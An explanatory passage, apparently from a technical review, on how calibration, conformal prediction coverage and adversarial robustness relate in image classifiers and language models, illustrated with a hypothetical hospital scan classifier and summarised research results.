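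The comparison also casts doubt on any general link between shift robustness and calibration. Models such as CLIP learn to match images with text, and classify a photograph by finding the label whose text fits it best. On sketches, silhouettes and other unusual pictures, 24 of these models kept an average of 100% of their ordinary accuracy, compared with 56% for standard versions of the same networks. But they were much worse calibrated on ordinary photographs, with a calibration error of 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for the standard versions.

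A correlation between reliability measures depends on which models are sampled. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial robustness falls as shift robustness rises among convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches. The two rise together among transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. Neither trend is visible across all the models combined.

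A result from a small sample may not hold in a larger one. An earlier study concluded that adversarial training improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this with three pairs of similar networks, in which the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 for the ordinary models and 0.09 for the adversarially trained ones. The advantage disappeared in their broader set of 11 pairs.

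### Underspecification

Corso and colleagues attribute the low correlations to underspecification, a term they take from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Choosing a model by its accuracy on such data leaves its other properties to chance.

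D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is how long that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β is 1.3 per day and D is one day, and when β is 0.4 per day and D is ten days. Both versions fit the early data perfectly, but at the peak of the epidemic about 3% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. If a computer fits the model to early data, its starting guess for D can determine which forecast it produces.

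Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so networks that perform almost equally well on ordinary images can still differ widely on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the network's initial values. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. One copy might therefore classify 15% of the pixelated photographs correctly and another 24%, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't help predict which would do better.

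Calibration can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values in the final stage of training. For two of the ten, plots of confidence against accuracy were nearly identical for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type absent from that data. This comparison covers only one pair of models and 287 test images from the new camera, so it shows only that such differences can occur.

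The evidence on adversarial attacks is theoretical and comes from a simple network in which one layer is random and only the other is trained. Two such networks with different random layers have the same error on ordinary data. But a small shift in the inputs, designed against one of them, can triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other. This is because each network is vulnerable to shifts in a different direction, which its random layer determines.

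The two-feature example becomes underspecified if S, like W, indicates the true label 90% of the time. A model that follows W and one that follows S are then equally accurate on unaltered scans, so testing accuracy on those scans can't distinguish them. The random seed might determine which feature the network learns, and therefore whether its adversarial accuracy is 0% or 90%.

Models with almost the same overall performance can make different predictions even without distribution shift or an adversarial attack. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* studied sets of such models.

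In the 2026 results, the models almost always agreed on cases where their average confidence was above 90%. Close to 50%, where the predicted label changes, disagreement rates rose to between 50% and 80%. Two equally accurate models could therefore give a patient with a borderline scan different diagnoses.

Underspecification is consistent with the low correlations that Corso and colleagues found, but their study can't separate its effect from other causes. Their models differed in design, training data and method as well as in random seed, and any of these differences could have changed one score without changing the other. D'Amour and colleagues varied only the random seed, but their experiments on real networks tested natural and artificial shifts in the data, not adversarial attacks.

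Both studies support measuring every property that matters before choosing a model. When underspecification leaves many models tied on accuracy, the hospital may be able to pick one with better calibration or robustness without losing accuracy.

### Language models and coverage

There is less evidence from outside image classification. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models acted as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one with 165 general research tasks and the other with 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded.

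The properties improved at different speeds. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, but whether an agent succeeded or failed still varied a good deal between identical runs. Most models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Better calibration didn't guarantee more informative confidence. On the research tasks, agents had become no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it.

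Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so their study measures only non-adversarial robustness. It also uses so few tasks that the calibration figures for single models are noisy. The study does support the general point that progress on one property doesn't carry over to the others.

None of these comparisons measured interval coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) measured it for five models that predict chronic kidney disease, using conformal prediction sets with a 90% target. On test patients from the original data, four models met the target, with coverage between 91.8% and 98.4%. The fifth, a logistic regression, reached 80.3%. On a small group of patients from a different hospital database, coverage for all five was between 20.6% and 24.7%.

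The conformal guarantee holds for any score, however badly calibrated, so miscalibrated probabilities can't be the whole explanation for the logistic regression's shortfall, though the paper attributes it to them. Chance plausibly contributed. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 patients, for which measured coverage has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, even before allowing for random variation in which patients were held out.

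## Does good calibration give good coverage, or the reverse?

Good calibration gives good coverage if it extends to all the probabilities a classifier assigns. Suppose the hospital's model is fully calibrated, so whenever it outputs a particular list of probabilities, the three diagnoses occur in those proportions. For each scan, the hospital builds a prediction set by adding labels, most probable first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. These sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, without a conformal step.

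For example, all scans with probabilities of 60% for benign tumour, 30% for cyst and 10% for malignant tumour get the same set, "benign or cyst", because the set depends only on the probabilities. If the model is fully calibrated, 60% of these lesions are benign tumours and 30% are cysts, so the set contains the truth for 90% of them. For any other list of probabilities, coverage also equals the total probability in the set, which is never below 90%. Average coverage over all scans is therefore at least 90%, and it will usually be higher because many sets contain more than 90% of the probability.

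This is stronger than marginal coverage because it holds separately for every list of probabilities. It is still weaker than conditional coverage, since coverage can differ between groups of scans with identical probabilities, such as scans from two different scanners.

### When only the top answer is calibrated

The usual ECE checks only the top answer, so an ECE of zero doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose a model gives every scan 60% for benign, 40% for cyst and 0% for malignant, when 60% of the lesions are benign and 40% are malignant. The top answer is right 60% of the time, which matches the model's confidence, so the ECE is zero. But the 90% set is "benign or cyst", which contains the true diagnosis for only 60% of patients and misses every malignant tumour.

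With two labels, a model that is calibrated on its top answer gets valid prediction sets, because the probability of one label fixes the probability of the other. With three or more labels, top-answer calibration guarantees only that coverage is at least as high as the model's accuracy, which is true of any sets that always include the top answer.

Class-wise calibration, which applies to each label separately, is enough for sets with a fixed cut-off. Suppose the hospital includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. Whether a set includes "malignant" then depends only on the probability of malignancy, and class-wise calibration means that this probability is right on average among the scans where the label is included. Adding this up over the labels shows that coverage equals the average total probability in the sets, so sets that contain 93% of the probability on average cover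 93% of the lesions. The argument doesn't work for sets built from a running total, because whether they include "malignant" also depends on the other labels' probabilities.

### Coverage without calibration

Good coverage doesn't imply good calibration, because conformal prediction reaches its target coverage whatever scores it starts from. Suppose a simpler classifier only separates malignant lesions from the rest, and the hospital uses one minus the probability as the conformal score. A temperature of 0.25 turns 80% confidence into 99.6%, and a temperature of 4 turns it into 59%. Split conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, which neither temperature changes, so all three versions of the classifier give the same prediction sets. But at most one of the three confidences can match how often the answers originally given 80% are correct.

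### Regression, where calibration can mean coverage

A regression model can report a whole distribution for each lesion's diameter instead of a single interval. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call such a model calibrated if:

P(truth ≤ stated pth percentile) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A tenth of all diameters should fall below the stated 10th percentile, half below the stated median, and so on. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile then contains 90% of diameters, and the range from the 25th to the 75th contains half. Calibration in this sense is correct marginal coverage at every level. Correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee it, since a model's 90% intervals could contain 90% of diameters while its 50% intervals contain 70%.

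Kuleshov and colleagues also give a method for correcting the percentiles. If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below the model's stated 95th percentile, the method relabels that point as the 80th percentile. It corrects the whole scale this way by fitting a curve that never decreases. For a neural network that outputs distributions, this reduced the calibration error on all eight standard data sets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. Because a calibrated model can still be uninformative, they also measure how narrow its distributions are.

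Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, found a more serious problem, which is that a model can pass this test perfectly with intervals of random width. Suppose the errors in predicted diameter follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm for every lesion. For each scan, the model draws a random number z from the same distribution and reports a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on its prediction, with a width of |z|.

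The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a standard Cauchy distribution, and so does the error divided by |z|. The true diameter therefore falls below the stated pth percentile with probability exactly p%. The 90% interval extends 6.3 × |z| mm on each side of the prediction. When |z| is 1, it contains practically every diameter. When |z| is 0.1, it extends only 0.63 mm on each side and contains 47% of them. Coverage averages exactly 90%, but a surgeon who took the narrow intervals as a sign of certainty would be badly misled.

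Levi and colleagues propose a definition that looks at cases with the same stated uncertainty:

average of (prediction − truth)² among cases with stated standard deviation σ = σ², for every σ

The new test sorts cases into bins by stated standard deviation and compares that value with the actual error in each bin. A Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, but the paper notes that a similar example exists with normal distributions. The random widths in that example fail the test, because the typical error is still 1 mm where the model states 0.1 mm. A model that states the same correct standard deviation for every case still passes, so the paper also reports how much the stated values vary.

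The new definition doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a model always outputs a standard deviation of 1 mm, and its predicted diameter is exactly right for three quarters of lesions and 2 mm off for the rest. Its mean squared error is 1 mm², which matches the predicted variance. But a 90% interval based on a normal distribution extends 1.64 mm each way, so it contains only 75% of the true diameters.

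### Why coverage is easier to guarantee

In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) compare the coverage and calibration guarantees possible for a yes-or-no outcome, given a trained model, a held-out set and no assumptions about the population. Coverage was already known to be possible, because split conformal prediction works with any score. For calibration, they proved that when scores vary continuously, no method that keeps different scores different can guarantee stated probabilities as close as desired to the true frequencies, however much held-out data is available.

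A continuous score almost never repeats, so held-out data usually contain only one diagnosis at each score. Suppose half of the lesions at every exact score are malignant in one population. In another, all lesions with the same exact score have the same diagnosis, but the diagnosis switches between neighbouring scores too finely and irregularly for anyone to follow. The held-out data look alike in both cases, with about half of the lesions malignant, but the true rate of malignancy at the next patient's score is 50% in the first population and either 0% or 100% in the second.

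A confidence interval for that rate has to be valid in both populations, so it must usually contain both 50% and either 0% or 100%. Gupta and colleagues show that if the interval must be right 90% of the time, its average width in some populations is at least 40 percentage points, however many scans the hospital holds out. They also show that a calibration guarantee can be converted into a confidence interval guarantee, and the reverse. For example, a model calibrated to within 5 points gives a valid interval of plus or minus 5 points, and the midpoint of a valid interval gives a calibrated probability. So at the same 90% certainty, no method of this kind can guarantee calibration to within less than 20 points.

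This rules out a guarantee for temperature scaling and for Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. Both give different probabilities to scans with different scores, so each probability still has at most one held-out outcome to support it. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that they work badly. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling can greatly reduce a network's ECE, and real diagnoses are unlikely to alternate between neighbouring scores. But temperature scaling relies on regularities like this in the data, whereas conformal coverage requires only exchangeability.

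Binning makes a guarantee possible. The hospital groups scans with similar scores and reports each bin's observed malignancy rate as the probability for every scan in it. Errors within a bin can't cancel and go unnoticed, as they can when bins are used only to measure ECE, because every scan in the bin gets the same probability.

The drawbacks are that the model no longer distinguishes between scans in the same bin and that the hospital needs a lot of data. With 500 held-out scans in ten equal bins, a standard bound guarantees the ten rates only to within 23 percentage points, with 90% certainty for all ten at once. With 10,000 scans, it guarantees them to within about 5 points. A sample of 500 scans is enough to meet a 90% coverage target on average, though the sets may not be useful. In the population where half of the lesions at every score are malignant, at least 80% of the sets must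 contain both labels to meet that target.

### What temperature scaling does to prediction sets

Many engineers apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, assuming that better probabilities make better prediction sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested this on six image classifiers, using 100 random data splits for each. They compared three scores: one minus the probability, adaptive prediction sets (APS), which use a running total of probabilities, and a version of APS that penalises large sets.

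At a 90% target, marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% for all three scores, with or without temperature scaling, as the conformal guarantee implies. The APS sets changed a good deal. For four of the classifiers, the results before and after temperature scaling were:

| Data and network | Temperature | Average APS set size | Coverage gap in the worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 points |
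| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 points |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 15.7 → 14.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 points |

The last column gives the average distance from 90% coverage for the 5% of classes furthest from that target. Better calibration therefore made the APS sets larger but spread their coverage more evenly across classes. With the simple score, the average set size for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, from 1.62 labels to 1.57, and coverage by class showed no clear trend.

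The sets get larger because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. The running totals then grow more slowly, so a scan needs more labels to reach a given threshold. The threshold also falls, because the held-out scans have lower totals too. The sets grow if the totals for a typical scan fall by more than the threshold does. Dabah and Tirer argue that this usually happens, because the held-out scans that determine a 90% threshold tend to be hard ones whose probabilities are already spread out, and flattening changes those less.

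Take a classifier with six labels and a temperature of 2. Suppose the threshold comes from one hard held-out scan whose true label ranks fourth:

| | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Running total that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard held-out scan | 25, 25, 16, 16, 9, 9% | 21, 21, 17, 17, 12.5, 12.5% | First four labels: 82% → 75% |
| Typical new scan | 81, 9, 4, 4, 1, 1% | 50, 17, 11, 11, 6, 6% | First two labels: 90% → 67% |

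Before scaling, the new scan needs two labels to reach the threshold of 82%. After scaling, the threshold falls to 75%, but the two labels total 67%, so the set needs a third label. This example uses Dabah and Tirer's assumption that the same held-out scan sets both thresholds. Their proof that the threshold falls is general, but their explanation of why sets grow relies on this assumption and holds only for small differences between scans. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, about a third of the sets grew, about half stayed the same and the rest shrank slightly.

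Dabah and Tirer don't explain why class coverage improves, and calibration itself may not be the cause. As they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 2, APS sets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet kept growing and the coverage gap in the worst classes tended to keep shrinking. Neither trend reversed at the temperature that gave the best calibration. They therefore recommend using two temperatures, one for the confidence that users see and another for the prediction sets. The second depends on whether it matters more to have small sets or to cover classes evenly.

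The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) studied 17 vision models pre-trained on large general collections of images. Calibrating the models' confidence enlarged the adaptive sets and typically reduced the differences in coverage between classes.

### Intervals that language models state

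A language model can state an interval in words, such as "between 10 and 15 million, with 90% confidence". Such an interval is not adjusted using held-out data, so its coverage depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were models that reasoned step by step before answering. Even for the base models, this is top-answer calibration, so it wouldn't guarantee coverage.

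Models' stated intervals have mostly been much too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation puzzles whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used population statistics, such as rates of smoking and diabetes. Two other papers tested forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds, including a strategy game that could be replayed 1,000 times from the same position.

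| Test | Models | Nominal level | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, estimation puzzles | Several small models | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | 11 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, news quantities | 11 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, strategy game | 24 | 90% | 22% to 77% |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to show a trend over time. In Hobor and colleagues' test, larger models had better coverage than smaller ones from the same company. For example, coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently change coverage.

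Models also adjust their intervals too little when the target coverage changes. In FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% of answers when the target was 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Qin and Andriushchenko tested three newer models at targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. These models widened their intervals for higher targets, but not enough, so coverage fell further below the target as the target rose.

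Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if it had access to only part of its own distribution of possible answers, without the tails. If that part held 65% of the distribution, coverage could never rise much above 65%, whatever the target. This fits the plateau but remains a hypothesis. Instead of using GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals, they also built sets from the probabilities it gave to each possible power of ten, adding the most likely values until the total probability reached the target. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The model's internal probabilities were still overconfident, but they were a better guide to its uncertainty than its stated intervals.

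Intervals can miss because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, found that 72% of the misses by nominal 95% intervals for causal effects were well centred but too narrow. Coverage was only loosely related to the agents' overall scores. In the strategy game, by contrast, many forecasts were too low. At the longest horizon, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. Widening such intervals equally on both sides would raise coverage, but inefficiently.

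The same models overestimated the probability of rare events in that game, giving an average of 13% to 34% to events that happened in about 2% of replays. Yet far more than 10% of outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals. This contrast is only suggestive, because Lee and colleagues chose the rare events by their true probability, and even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities can look too high on events chosen that way.

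Models can state intervals whose coverage is close to the stated level. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast results published after the models' training data ended. The 80% intervals stated by five recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, while those stated by the older GPT-5.1 contained 65.3%. Intervals were wider on questions that proved harder to forecast. The 1,459 questions come from only 36 papers, and results from the same paper are likely to be related, so these percentages are less certain than the number of questions suggests.

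Conformal prediction can repair poor intervals without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues used 500 puzzles with known answers to decide how far to extend each interval. On 500 other puzzles, coverage of the nominal 99% intervals was then close to 99%. Hobor and colleagues multiplied each interval's width by a factor learned from held-out questions, so intervals grew more where the model had expressed more doubt. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and data set. But each factor came from at most about 30 held-out questions, few enough that the true coverage varies by about 3 points depending on which questions are drawn.

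## Does resistance to attack go with accurate confidence?

An attack can greatly change a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Adversarial accuracy counts a scan as safe if the label stays correct, whatever happens to its probability. Suppose the hospital's model labels a scan "malignant" with 90% confidence, and an attacker alters the scan so that the label stays the same but the confidence falls to 45%. This changes the model's calibration but not its accuracy or adversarial accuracy.

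The hospital sends scans below 70% confidence to a second radiologist. An attacker could overload that radiologist by lowering the model's confidence on easy scans, or keep errors from being reviewed by raising its confidence on scans it gets wrong. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that uses confidence to price loans. If an attacker shifts the confidences, the lender may underestimate its risks or charge uncompetitive rates, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

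### Attacks that leave the answer alone

These attacks search within a budget, as attacks on the label do, but reject any change that alters the model's answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested attacks that lower confidence, raise it or move it to a random level. Their most damaging attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. In theory, it can push the expected calibration error (ECE) up to:

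highest possible ECE = 1 − accuracy ÷ number of labels

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence has a gap of 1. The confidence in a correct answer can't fall below one divided by the number of labels, because the answer must remain the most probable label. For the hospital's classifier, which has 84% accuracy and three labels, the maximum average gap is therefore 0.72.

On CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues attacked a network with 88.1% accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.052 to 0.606 with no change in accuracy. Lowering every confidence score raised the ECE to 0.540, but raising every score increased it only to 0.124. Raising confidence has a limited effect on an accurate model because a model that gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, here about 12%.

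Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For images with a confidence of about 90%, the attack had to query the model an average of 8.5 times to lower confidence by 10 points and 36.5 times to raise it by 10.

Tools that look for tampered images were often less accurate on these attacks than on ordinary label attacks. One detector perfectly separated clean CIFAR-100 images from images altered by a label attack. When the same kind of attack only lowered confidence, the detector ranked an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one about 71% of the time. When the attack raised confidence, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing.

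### What adversarial training protects, and what it costs

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answers under attack, and it might be expected to stabilise confidence too. Emde and colleagues tested this with one ordinary and one adversarially trained network on each of two data sets. Every attack had to preserve the label. The table gives the calibration error, measured with equal-count bins, for ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

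| Effect of the attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.06% | 20.69% | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lowers the true label's probability | 18.79% | 23.51% | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raises the true label's probability | 2.49% | 21.84% | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lowers confidence in the model's answer | 11.87% | 25.59% | 25.17% | 13.54% |
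| Raises confidence in the model's answer | 5.19% | 11.92% | 23.72% | 0.91% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training gave a good deal of protection. The ordinary network's error rose from 3.70% to 47.23% under its worst attack, while the adversarially trained network's rose only from 9.03% to 13.54% under its own. The worst attack on the ordinary network lowered the true label's probability, which makes correct answers less confident and tends to make wrong ones more confident, whereas the worst attack on the adversarially trained network lowered confidence in all its answers.

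On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network's calibration error was more than twice the ordinary network's for ImageNet and nearly seven times as high for CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's error on unaltered images (20.69%) was higher than the ordinary network's error under the worst of the four attacks (18.79%).

These figures come from only one network of each kind per data set. Emde and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 3/255 but attacked it with changes of up to 8/255. The figures under attack are only lower bounds on the worst case.

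The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network must have been mostly underconfident. Its calibration error fell from 20.69% to 11.92% when an attack raised its confidence in its own answers, and rose to 25.59% when an attack lowered that confidence. An overconfident network would have shown the opposite pattern. The adversarially trained ImageNet network was probably underconfident too, since an attacker who tried to make it overconfident within this budget would have left it almost perfectly calibrated.

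### One confidence for two kinds of scan

The hospital's adversarially trained model shows how this underconfidence could arise. It reads 780 of 1,000 unaltered scans correctly, but only 450 of 1,000 attacked ones. Suppose it can't tell the two kinds apart and gives every scan 60% confidence. It is then underconfident by 18 points on unaltered scans and overconfident by 15 points on attacked ones. A confidence of 78% would be right for the unaltered scans but 33 points too high for the attacked ones.

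Adversarial training uses altered images, on which a network makes more mistakes. Minimising the training loss therefore fits the network's confidence to those harder images, and that confidence may be too low for unaltered ones. This is a plausible explanation for the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although Emde and colleagues didn't test it.

Temperature scaling could correct much of this underconfidence on ordinary scans. A temperature below 1 would raise the hospital model's confidence from 60% towards 78%, but it would also raise confidence on attacked scans, where the model is already overconfident. The hospital has to decide which scans to calibrate the model for.

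### Less overconfident but not always better calibrated

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, seem to report better results for adversarial training. They collected 71 robust models from RobustBench and trained a version of each design without adversarial training or extra data. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images.

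The disagreement is largely about the word "overconfident". Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a model's average confidence when it is wrong, and underconfidence as how far its average confidence falls short of 100% when it is right. The two are related to the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

mean confidence − accuracy = (overconfidence × share of wrong answers) − (underconfidence × share of right answers)

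The ordinary hospital model gives 600 scans 95% confidence and is wrong on 60 of them. It gives the other 400 scans 70% confidence and is wrong on 100. Its average confidence when wrong is therefore about 79%. The adversarially trained version gives every scan 60%, so overconfidence by this definition falls from 79% to 60%. But its ECE on unaltered scans is 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary model.

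A perfectly calibrated model can count as very overconfident by this definition. If it gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its confidence in its wrong answers is 80%. To reach the ideal of zero overconfidence and zero underconfidence, a model must give every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong answer 0%.

Adversarial training can therefore lower confidence in wrong answers but still worsen calibration if it lowers confidence in correct answers too much. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that robust models are not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images. Similarly, Hesse and colleagues compared 11 pairs of networks and found no clear effect of adversarial training on calibration error. The effect can depend on how overconfident a network was to begin with.

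Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for robust ones. A classifier that is usually right and highly confident can't have an average gap between confidence and accuracy as large as 0.67. Their general formula allows versions that give more weight to the largest gaps, which may explain the figure, but the figure isn't comparable with an ordinary ECE. They also report lower calibration error for a few robust ImageNet models than for ordinary ones, the reverse of what Emde and colleagues found with their single pair of models.

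The evidence for robust models is stronger on attacked images. When Grabinski and colleagues used the gradient-based attack PGD, ordinary models became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the robust models' confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On unaltered images, both kinds of model separated them about equally well.

The robust models' advantage also largely disappeared under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack it uses. A hospital that relied on low confidence to reveal tampering would therefore need to test that signal against kinds of attack not used in training.

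Network design also mattered. Two adversarially trained networks had high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. One used a modified way of shrinking images between layers, and the other used an unusual activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a robust network does not have to be underconfident.

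### Images that are easy to attack

Robustness and calibration can also be linked within a single model. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested one ordinary network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured how hard each test image was to attack by the smallest ℓ2 change their attack needed to alter the label. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups by this distance and compared confidence with accuracy in each group.

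Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three data sets. In general, the images easiest to attack had the largest calibration errors, and those hardest to attack had errors close to zero. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

An image that needs only a tiny change to get a different label lies close to the boundary between two labels. A good model should be unsure about such an image, but ordinary networks often aren't. When Qin and colleagues trained several copies of each network, the copies' probabilities also varied more on these images. The low calibration error on images that need a large change is less surprising. If a network is right about nearly every image in a group and gives them all close to 100% confidence,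 it has little room for calibration error.

Qin and colleagues used this pattern to change how networks learn. In ordinary training, the target is 100% for the true label and 0% for every other. Label smoothing uses softer targets, such as 90% for the true label and 5% for each of two others. Their method sorts the training images by how easy they are to attack and gives each group its own target. It then adjusts the target after each round of training, using held-out images that are about equally easy to attack:

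new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The number α controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.1 and the network is 10 points overconfident on one group, a target of 95% falls to 94%. The method therefore softens the labels most where the network is most overconfident.

Qin and colleagues report that their method gives better calibration than earlier forms of label smoothing on all three data sets, particularly on shifted data. It uses attacks only to sort the training images, so it doesn't train the network to resist attacks.

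The pattern within a model is compatible with the near-zero correlations between models that Corso, Hesse and their colleagues found. Fooling one network might take larger changes to every image than fooling another, yet both might be equally overconfident on their most vulnerable tenth of images. Engineers can use how easily each image is attacked to help find overconfident predictions, but not to determine which of two networks has the lower ECE.

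### A worst case for calibration

An attack can only show that calibration error can reach a certain level. To estimate how much worse it could get, Emde and colleagues use randomized smoothing. Besides certifying a label up to an ℓ2 distance R, it can limit how far the confidence moves. If the average confidence over the noisy copies is z and the noise has standard deviation σ, then within distance R the confidence stays between:

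Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

Here Φ(x), the inverse of Φ⁻¹, is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. If z is 80%, σ is 0.5 and R is 0.25, the attacker can move the confidence only within a range of about 63% to 91%, ignoring the error from using a finite number of copies.

Each scan contributes its own squared error to the Brier score, so the score is worst when every correct answer has the lowest confidence these limits allow and every wrong answer has the highest.

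The same rule can badly underestimate the worst ECE, because opposite errors cancel inside a bin. Take two scans and ten equal-width bins. The model is right about scan A, whose confidence can range from 61% to 71%, and wrong about scan B, whose confidence can range from 59% to 69%:

| Choice of confidences | Scan A (right) | Scan B (wrong) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for the Brier score | 61% | 69% | 0.314 | 0.15 |
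| Scan A in a higher bin | 71% | 69% | 0.280 | 0.49 |

In the upper row, both scans are in the bin from 60% to 70%. Their mean confidence is 65% and their accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.15. Raising scan A to 71% brings its confidence closer to the truth but puts it in another bin. The two errors no longer cancel, and the ECE more than triples. Calculating the worst ECE therefore requires both the limits on each confidence and the distribution of answers among the bins that raises it most.

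Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They choose a confidence and a bin for each answer to make the binned ECE as large as possible. Each answer must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both its certified limits and that bin.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so the solver temporarily lets an answer belong partly to several bins, adjusts the confidences and assignments in turn, and gradually forces each answer into a single bin. This took less than two minutes on a graphics card for 7,000 answers and 15 bins.

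Emde and colleagues call the result an approximate certified calibration error because it is not a strict guarantee. It may be too low if the solver misses the most damaging combination, or too high if the limits on confidence are wider than any real change to the images could achieve. It covers only answers whose labels they could certify, and it describes the binned ECE on one test set rather than the error in a wider population.

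Emde and colleagues estimated high worst-case ECE in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the best. The lowest estimate among these models was 10.90% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 and 49.30% at 0.5. For ImageNet, the lowest estimate at 0.5 was 63.69%.

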